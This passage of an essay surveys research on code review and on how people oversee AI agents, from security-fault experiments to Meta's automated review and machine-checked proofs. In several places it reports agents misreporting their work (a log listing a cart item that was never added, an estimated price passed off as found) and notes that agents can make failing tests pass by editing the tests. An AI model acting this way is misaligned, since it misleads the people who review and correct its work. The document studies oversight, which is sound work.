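| Discounts and shipping: five short files, two faults | 102 of 212 (48%) |
| Whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, one to seven problems each | Half, in the median review |

The first two rows add up all participants, so 28 people with three faults each make 84 chances to find one. Researchers choose faults that are neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find, because an experiment in which everyone or no one succeeds can't show a difference between groups. Fregnan and colleagues tested theirs in a pilot study, and Tufano and colleagues avoided problems that were very easy to detect. We therefore can't conclude from these results that reviewers find about half of all faults. The averages also combine faults that participants found at very different rates;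 in the arcade game, for example, only one participant found the third fault.

Small changes are still a good idea because they are easier to understand and undo, and reviewers get to them sooner. At Google, the median wait for a first response was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. But a 50-line diff can contain a fault that most readers miss, and no study has identified a number of lines at which review stops working.

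### Asking reviewers to look for security faults

Only 5 of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted were about security. This may be because reviewers don't know enough about security or because they don't think of it. Larissa Braz and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes a study in which 146 participants reviewed code that accepted outside input without checking it properly. This common, well-known weakness can let an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary form. Many participants missed it at first but found it after the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, so they evidently had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. Another 60 participants, about 41%, couldn't find it even after the warning.

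The second experiment, *Less is More*, followed in 2022 with 150 participants. Explicitly asking people to focus on security, instead of giving them the usual request to review a change, made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the checklist was tailored to the change.

Checklists have done only slightly better for faults in general. In *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?*, Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues compared free review with two kinds of checklist and found no strong relationship between the guidance and how well people did. Most participants had little or no reviewing experience, so the result may not apply to professionals.

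Asking people to look for one kind of fault may not distract them from others. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, summarised by Fregnan and colleagues, participants saw an existing review comment that pointed out a bug. The comment reminded them of a kind of bug they usually didn't look for, and it didn't make them overlook other kinds.

A one-sentence request is therefore worth adding to a change that handles passwords, payments or input from strangers. The request might work less well in daily use than in an experiment, because people tend to stop reading a sentence that appears on every pull request.

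### Text compared with text

None of these experiments compared text with other formats. Participants read code in one pull request or two, or with a file at the top or bottom of the list. Sadowski and colleagues excluded changes that affected only binary files, because Google's diff tool counted no changed lines in them. There is no figure for screenshots or Word documents to compare with the 61% and 36% for the discount fault. Research on how people inspect spreadsheets comes closest, but it is a separate field with its own methods.

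The experiments don't show that a diff is better than the full text. Reviewers of whole programs found about the same share of the planted problems as reviewers of changes did, but the programs, problems and people were all different, so the similarity means little.

This research therefore supports text formats only indirectly. An author can split a text change into two pull requests, put the riskiest file first or direct the reviewer to a particular line. These techniques are harder to use with a recording of clicks or a file that only one program can open. But their measured benefits are modest or uncertain, and the largest effect in this research came from asking reviewers to look for security faults, which would work just as well with a screenshot.

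Some faults may be easier to see in a screenshot of the form than in a diff. The owner could notice a delivery threshold of 5040 just as quickly in either, but the accidental change to the tax setting would probably be easier to find in a diff. To find out how much easier, researchers would have to show the same faults to one group as a diff and to another as screenshots.

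## Are an agent's mistakes easier to see in files or in a record of its actions?

Someone checking an agent's work can look at the artifact or at the trace. The shop's owner can open the settings file and read the new delivery threshold, or go back through the commands, clicks and messages that led to it. De Masi's case for the terminal is mostly about the trace. De Masi argues that a terminal makes an agent's actions easy to follow by default, while designers of graphical programs have to deliberately make them easy to follow.

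### The argument for the terminal

De Masi's argument starts with text, which both language models and terminals read and write. The user can read the exact command that the agent writes and the terminal runs. A GUI agent has to work out from a screenshot where to click. De Masi cites two experiments from other research in support. In one, agents did 10.7 percentage points better on a test of software repairs with a text interface designed for them than with the ordinary Linux command line. In the other, agents that acted by writing Python had success rates up to 20% higher than agents that filled in a fixed data format. Both experiments compared one kind of text with another and measured how well agents work, so neither shows that people check text better.

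A terminal shows an agent's explanations and actions in a single stream, and there is some evidence that separating them causes trouble. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how agents cope with web pages designed to manipulate people. Participants who supervised an agent saw its written plan in one panel and its live actions in another. Eight of them described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. A terminal would have shown both in one place and let the participants scroll back.

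But one stream can mix text from different sources. In De Masi's example, an agent fixing a login bug reports finding a missing check on line 42. It then shows a diff, asks for approval and reports that all 14 tests passed. Software can compute the diff from the files, and a test program can count the passes, but the claim about line 42 comes only from the model. All of this text appears in the same typeface, so a hurried reader may give it all the same weight.

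The last step is that plain language opens the terminal to people who never learned its commands. This makes it easier to ask for something, but checking the answer is a different skill. In another of De Masi's examples, a user asks for all Python files larger than one megabyte, and the agent lists two. Without an agent, the user would have had to type this:

```
find . -name "*.py" -size +1M -exec ls -lh {} +
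```

The agent's reply doesn't include the command it ran, so the user can't tell whether the search covered the right folder. Newcomers, who benefit most from plain language, probably couldn't read the command even if the harness displayed it.

Nobody appears to have published the experiment De Masi proposed, which would compare a text stream with a screen replay of the same task. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest study. Its 37 participants, most of them new to GUI agents, supervised recorded runs of an agent that worked in several applications. Each participant used two displays. One was a video of the screen with a chat window beside it. The other added a table of the relevant fields, with the value the user wanted, the value now on screen and a mark on anything that had to stay the same. In the shop, such a table would put the observed 5040 next to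 the desired 40, and it would flag a change to the tax setting if the owner had marked that setting as protected.

Participants trusted the agent more with the table, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.4 with the video. When something changed during a task and they had to step in, they succeeded equally often with either display, in 18 of 35 scored cases. With both displays, they were about 70% confident that they knew what the agent had done, but they got every question about it right in 12 of 21 cases with the table and 9 of 20 with the video. They were therefore less overconfident with the table, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

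The equal success rates are also hard to interpret. Nobody succeeded with both displays, although about nine people should have done so by chance. Yang, Pu and colleagues conclude that success depended on how each individual intervened, but if so, some people should have succeeded with both. The way the experiment assigned or scored its tasks may explain why none did. Since both displays were graphical, the study can't settle whether text or a graphical display works better. It does show that people can come to trust an agent more without getting better at correcting it.

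### Reading the trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people find errors in a trace. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The agent ran in Microsoft's Magentic-UI and did most of its work in a web browser. Its trace consisted of a plan, a written description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

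In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could inspect the trace, correct the plan and take over the browser. Of the attempts that ran to the end, 1 of 9 still gave a wrong result for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium.

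In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log was wrong even though it was readable text in chronological order, much like the record De Masi recommends. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the cart.

The aquarium task mostly failed for another reason. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate instead, and only three of the participants noticed. The answer was a sum of money that looked just as plausible with an estimate in it, so someone who saw only the answer had no reason to doubt it. The trace contained a reason for doubt, but participants found it long and repetitive. Some saw a warning sign and didn't act on it. One said, "I'm just gonna trust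 it," after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with claims linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each display was tested with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions, and each percentage is based on only 23 judgements. Participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible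 sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly.

Participants took longer with the checklist, and some found it confusing because it had so little connection to what the agent had done. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

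| | Original display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (-0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 (-1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The intervals are wide, and only the one for confidence excludes zero, barely.

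The accuracy result is even less encouraging than 0.18 suggests, because the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. The new display also made people faster when they found an error and more confident when they missed one.

One likely reason is that the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. It looked like an independent inspection of the result, but it repeated the agent's claims in a form that was easier to believe. Software computes a diff from the two versions of a file, so errors in the agent's account don't affect it. In the pizza case, the equivalent would have been a comparison of the cart before and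 after.

A graphical display can still make a trace of text commands easier to read. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With a graphical display, they averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right. With the agent's standard dashboard, which contained the same kinds of information, they averaged 145 seconds and got 80% right. But the participants had a specific question each time and guidance on where to look, whereas someone overseeing an agent usually has to notice a problem that nobody has asked about.

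### Checking the agent's code

Code should be a good case for checking the result, since people can read it, run it and test it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this by having 36 participants complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, it made a mistake that caused the supplied checks to fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it left a silent defect, which passes the visible checks and which people can find only by reading, reasoning or extra tests. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

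In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code still gave the right total on the supplied example. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rarely just accepted the code. Almost all of them did something beyond the required check, but many of these efforts had no chance of finding the fault:

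| How far the participant got | Tasks with a silent defect (71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects without this kind of targeted check. The largest drop in the table is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In another five, output on the screen revealed the defect, but people didn't understand what it meant.

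Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Their confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success. After the first three tasks, the researchers told participants how their solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, but when they failed, they were still about as confident as before.

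Asking people how thoroughly they had checked gave a better signal. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they succeeded, though finding the defect may itself have made them feel thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have helped on the other tasks.

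Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that people will learn to supervise agents just by using them. The effect of programming skill also bears on De Masi's point about low barriers, because an agent lets people produce code they aren't skilled enough to check.

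A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call this result suggestive, since the second group had only six people and the faults varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. If it holds up, users will find it hard to stay alert when an agent is usually right.

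The experiment didn't test diffs, because the agent edited the file directly in an ordinary code editor and participants saw the new code with no changes marked. A diff might not have helped much anyway, since each task asked for a new function and the first diff would have been almost all added lines. Diffs should help more when an agent changes a few lines of a long program, but no one has measured that with agents in a comparable way. The 39% also can't be compared with the roughly half of planted faults that people found in the experiments on ordinary code review, because the faults and the participants were different.

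### What developers actually look at

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them at Microsoft. They did most of their oversight before or after the agent worked. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, forbade certain actions and drafted a plan with the agent. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. One described going through the diff file by file, as with a colleague's code. The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning.

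They had a good reason, since they mostly gave their agents small, short tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now often work much longer on their own. Longer runs are less practical to watch, but they also give an agent more time to go wrong before anyone looks. Habits vary outside this group, and in a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners review an agent's changes step by step.

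Even reviewing the result was a lot of work. Several developers found the agent's code harder to understand because they hadn't written it. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed something else. A diff against the last version they had reviewed would limit the second review to the lines that changed, although a small change can still affect code elsewhere.

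To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Dissanayake's silent defects were designed to get past the second shortcut. The fourth can be hard to distinguish from a proper review. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said that "they looked legit".

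Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Tests at least run the code, whereas a plan is written before the work begins, and the agent may have departed from it. The agent's closing message also leaves out a lot. In the coding sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), it referred to only about one action in eleven. A participant in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegated tasks that went wrong, decided to always review the diff instead of trusting the agent's summary.

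### Reviewing a finished batch

In De Masi's terminal, the agent asks for approval as it works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who receive many such requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Among other remedies, they recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present the whole batch as a diff.

Suppose the shop's owner wants the lower delivery threshold to appear everywhere. The agent has to change the settings file, the banner on the home page and the answer on the help page. If it asks about each edit separately and forgets the help page, the owner sees two sensible changes and approves them, with no natural moment to ask what is missing. With a single diff of the finished work, the owner can judge the edits together and has a better chance of noticing that the help page isn't among them.

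The paper argues for better support of human overseers but doesn't test batch review. A batch can grow so large that nobody reads it properly. Batch review, like any review at the end, also comes too late for an action that can't be undone, such as an email to 10,000 customers. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want agents to stop for explicit verification before consequential steps. They also argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors, and that someone needs to be able to intervene while the agent works.

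Two of their other proposals address overconfidence. One is to have people write down their own answer before they see the agent's. For the charges task, that could mean noting in advance that a charge and an equal refund must add up to zero. The other is to plant known errors in an agent's output from time to time and count how many the reviewers catch. A company would then know how well its reviewers do without relying on how sure they feel. Planting errors takes time and uses up goodwill, and the errors have to resemble the ones agents really make.

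### When the result is enough

None of this research shows that people find more mistakes in files than in traces. One group caught 13 of 24 wrong answers from a web agent and another fixed 28 of 71 defects in Python code, but their tasks were different, and fixing a fault is usually harder than rejecting an answer. A fair comparison would use the same mistakes in both forms, giving one group the files, another the traces, and ideally a third group both.

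The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they suggest that the better place to look depends on whether the person can recognise a correct result. The participant with the pizza order knew what should be in the cart, so it was better to check the cart, and the log only made checking harder. With the aquarium passes, nobody knew the right answer in advance. The error was in the source of a number, and a person could find it only by going back over the agent's steps or looking up the price again. The charges task was in between, because the code contained everything needed to find the mistake, but only someone who thought of the right test could find it.

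The owner can normally check the change to the delivery threshold from the result alone. The owner asked for 40, and the diff shows 40 and an unchanged tax setting. If the owner instead asks the agent to find the lowest threshold at which free delivery still pays for itself, the diff might show a change from 50 to 43. That diff would be just as short and easy to read, but the owner couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the shop's postage costs or guessed them.

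## What happens to review when agents write the changes?

In the experiments described so far, each participant had agreed to read a handful of changes. At work, other people fill a reviewer's queue, and agents let them fill it faster.

### A longer queue

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that, over one year at Meta, significant lines per change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now sends about three times as many lines to review as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Anthropic has described rebuilding its version control system after merges rose more than tenfold. Both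 companies develop AI models, so they are probably ahead of most others.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on data from Jellyfish, a platform companies use to track their engineers' work. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the paper's November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Because the firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare a firm before and after adoption and use the other firms to account for trends that affected everyone.

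| After a firm adopts coding agents | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks in the firm's tracking system | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

On these figures the average pull request grew by only about 6% (1.44 / 1.357), so the doubling at Meta may be unusual.

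Reviews also took 58.5% longer once someone had started them, so the longer time to approval doesn't come only from changes waiting longer. In an August version of the paper, which covered 718 firms, a larger share of changes needed revisions. People at these firms apparently still read what agents write. Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to the volume of changes by approving them unread, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still cautions that firms that pay for this kind of analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper counts bug reports rather than outages.

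Hiring more reviewers would help less than expected, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the data, and new employees don't know it yet.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. It compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, though they went through no more rounds of correction. Automated review replaced part of the human review, and the share of changes the company later reverted stayed stable.

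In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said their projects had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Open-source projects make their review records public, so researchers can count who took part. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests on GitHub. They compared agents' pull requests with human ones from the same repositories:

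| | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by humans (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those, reviewed only by humans | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those, reviewed only by AI | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those, reviewed by both | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Any human took part (share of all pull requests) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last row shows that people took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests about equally often, although the second row suggests that they have largely stopped reviewing agents' work. When people reviewed agents' pull requests, an AI reviewer was more often involved as well. AI alone handled more than half of the reviewed pull requests even when a human had written the code.

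On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed formatting check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. An instruction can come from careful reading, but it can also just pass on an error message. The other comments don't all show that someone read the change either, because Duma and colleagues counted "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") as human review.

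They also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, since they couldn't tell silent approval from no review. By that rule, many changes at Google would count as unreviewed, because the typical reviewer there approves without commenting. The table therefore shows who left a record that an auditor could use later, but not how many people read the code.

### Why the studies disagree

Published studies contradict each other on whether agents' pull requests are larger than human ones, whether projects accept them more readily, and how much effort they take to review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that reasonable choices in analyzing their own data could reverse a result.

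One such choice is who counts as a reviewer. In their sample, 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who started the agent. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to lower the threshold to 40, reads the diff and merges it. This could count as an independent review, because the owner didn't write the change. It could also count as an author checking their own work, because the owner ordered the change and nobody else looked at it. Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human ones if reviews like the owner's count as independent, and less if they don't.

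The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review also depends on which repositories are counted. It was 61% across all the popular repositories in the AIDev dataset, but only 29% in those where the dataset also included human pull requests. Both figures come from the same paper.

AIDev can also hide differences between human and agent pull requests. Its makers chose the human pull requests to match the agents' in certain characteristics, so a researcher who compares those characteristics will tend to find too few differences. The dataset also lists some pull requests as human that automated agents created, so a study that includes them would partly compare agents with agents. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 such pull requests.

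*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests in open-source AI projects were less likely to receive a review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. So the typical person who uses AI gets about as much review as anyone else, while a small number of heavy users merge a lot of code with little review. The unweighted gap is still more useful to someone who wants to know how much unread code a project contains.

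Review habits are also changing quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the human level of about 14%. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true, since more pull requests can get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

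Effort is the hardest of the three to measure because researchers mostly infer it from time and comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones. The company with the doubling mandate, however, took longer over AI-written changes. A fast merge may mean an easy change, a skipped review or a developer who merges their own agent's work. The same paper found differences in comments, changed files and merge time that were statistically significant but negligible in size, which can happen when a sample includes enough pull requests.

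Comments per line can fall without reviewers working less. In the open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, including on human-written code. If pull requests doubled in size and reviewers left the same number of comments on each, the rate would halve, and each line would get half the attention.

### What reviewers at Microsoft found helpful

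Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 Microsoft developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. At least half the time, 47% said they encountered an overly large pull request, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

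Reviewers have more work to do when authors don't know their own code. 49% of developers said they now more often meet authors who can't explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. When a reviewer asks why a line is there, some authors now answer that the AI wrote it and they left it in.

Most of these developers also use AI to review. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. Yet none of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16), probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. The survey can't show whether they would be even further behind without it, but it provides no evidence that AI review alone clears the queue.

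AI reviewers also give people more to read. Of the respondents, 53% said the AI's comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important issues that often. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time about whether their own review was good enough.

Newman and colleagues asked respondents which other strategies they had used or seen in use, and which two of those were most helpful. The last column below divides the "most helpful" figure by the "used or seen" figure, because a rarely used strategy can't get many votes.

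| Strategy | Used or seen | In the top two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% | 37% |
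| Block changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Training and sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% | 14% |

Self-review and explanations do well on either measure. Both move work from the reviewer to the author, who can do it with an AI tool. Blocking large changes and training look much better once the ratio accounts for how rare they are, though people who knew only one or two strategies had little to choose from. These results are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether reviewers found more faults. Only 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it.

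An agent can explain the intent of a change with little effort, but it can easily get that intent wrong. If the shop's owner wrote "lower the threshold to 40, leave tax alone", that sentence is more useful to include in the pull request than the agent's account of the change, because a reviewer can compare the diff with what the owner asked for.

### Letting machines do the checking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of surveyed developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code. Defenders of text formats reasonably reply that machines can read text too, so people don't have to read all of it. A program can do little with a recording of clicks, but it can check a settings file or a piece of code in several ways before a person sees it.

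A type checker verifies that each value is of the right kind, so it would reject the word "forty" as a delivery threshold. A rule that the threshold must lie between 0 and 500 would reject 5040. Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, and many such tools flag a missing "break", the shipping fault that about half of Fregnan's participants overlooked. A test runs the program on an example, such as a basket of 45 euros that should get free delivery. These checks give the same result every time and are as thorough on later files as on the first.

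None of them would detect the mismatch if a comment described a discount for level 2 but the code started it at level 3, unless someone had written a test for level 2. An AI reviewer might, since it can read the comment as well as the code.

Meta combines these methods in RADAR, a system that approves some changes without any human review. The description by Adams and colleagues shows how many conditions Meta attaches to this. For a change that an agent wrote:

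1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law. The agent must be working from an approved set of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as removing unused code. Those instructions must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only the safest half of changes qualify if the instructions are on a trusted list, and only the safest fifth if they aren't.
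3. An AI reviewer reads the diff and sorts every edit into safe categories, such as formatting, or risky ones, such as a possible security hole. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and a single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
4. An approved change joins the shared code after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted its changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and its changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if the AI reviewer contributed nothing. Adams and colleagues say that their comparison is not a causal estimate. To get one, Meta could send a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

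The paper also reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time. The corrected figure still compares routine changes with all other changes.

RADAR is still good evidence that a company can take a large volume of dull work off its reviewers, but we learn less from it about the changes that remain. For those, Meta has built Spotlight, an AI reviewer that marks the parts of a diff most worth a person's attention. In the test described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), Spotlight succeeds on a change if at least one of its top five findings points to the location of a real defect, so it can pass with four useless findings or with other defects left unmarked. The test also leaves out problems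 that nobody could identify from the diff alone. That is fair to the tool, but some of the worst mistakes are of that kind, such as the environment variable that overrides the shop's settings file and appears nowhere in the diff.

### A proof that a machine checked

The case for reading less is strongest in mathematics. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI had released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, found by its AI. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. There are 2^n combinations, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis is that for some constant c above zero, no method solves every such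 puzzle in about 2^(cn) steps. Refuting it requires showing that for every c above zero, however small, some method does.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In Lean, people or AI models write mathematical definitions and arguments as text, and a program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. Readers don't have to trust the model that found the argument, and they can skip thousands of steps without risking that one is wrong. Tests for ordinary software give much weaker assurance, because they cover only the examples that someone thought of.

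Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written. Only people can judge whether the formal statement matches what people mean by the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose the definition of running time accidentally counted a search through all 2^n combinations as one step. A "fast" method would then be trivial, and Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would show nothing about the real hypothesis. A careful reader therefore has to check the definitions of 3-SAT, a method and a step, as well as which assumptions the proof relies on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but checking them takes someone who knows the subject.

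The same division of labour would work for the shop, up to a point. The owner could state formally that every basket worth 40 euros or more gets free delivery, and a program could prove that the code follows this rule. But the owner would still have to decide whether "worth" includes tax, because the program could prove that code follows either version of the rule. Neither proof would show whether a threshold of 40 euros is good for business.

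Most software has no such statement. It has tests, and agents often write those too. An agent that misunderstands the task can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will pass. An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. Reviewers with little time should therefore read changes to tests and rules before they read the code. Meta takes a similar precaution with RADAR, which won't automatically merge changes from a set of agent instructions with "test" in its name, so that people continue to oversee the testing system.

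Machine checks also don't teach anyone how the code works. Houck notes that RADAR's own developers warn that people may learn less from each other as automated review expands. At Microsoft, 62% of respondents said their exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring. One interviewee had built an agent that could do his daily reviews, but hesitated to let it run by itself because reviewing was how he kept up with the product. If he stopped, he would also become a worse judge of the changes the agent passed on to him.

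## In what form should the model write its edits?

Reviewers usually read a diff that the model didn't write. The model can retype a whole file, quote one line and its replacement, or write a small program that makes the change, and in each case the harness can compare the old file with the new one afterwards. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026), a blog post about building harnesses, describes an agent that renames a parameter across four files. The agent writes a script that lists each old piece of text, its replacement and how many times the old text should occur. The script checks all the counts before changing anything and stops if one is wrong. The agent then runs the tests and prints a summary of the diff. A reviewer can read the full diff without seeing the script.

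The notation that the model writes, its edit format, still matters to the reviewer because it affects which mistakes end up in the file. Cheng and colleagues define an edit format as a pair of functions. If C is the old text and C' the new one, Diff(C, C') produces a description of the edit, and Patch applies a description to the old text. Together they must satisfy

Patch(C, Diff(C, C')) = C'

Applying the description to the old text must give exactly the new text. Rewriting the whole file is a special case where the description is the new file, so Diff(C, C') = C', and Patch ignores the old text and returns the description unchanged.

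This condition covers only descriptions that a program has computed from two existing versions. When a model edits a file, the new version doesn't exist yet, so the model writes the description directly. That description may fail to apply, or it may apply but produce the wrong file. Formats that satisfy the condition can therefore differ greatly in how often models get them wrong.

### One edit in five notations

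Suppose the shop's settings file also has a section for express delivery, with the same minimum order:

```
12  free_delivery:
13    enabled: true
14    title: Free delivery
15    minimum_order_amount: 50
16    include_tax: false
17    countries: all
18    sort_order: 1
19  express_delivery:
20    enabled: true
21    title: Express delivery
22    minimum_order_amount: 50
```

The agent should change line 15 to 40 and leave line 22 alone.

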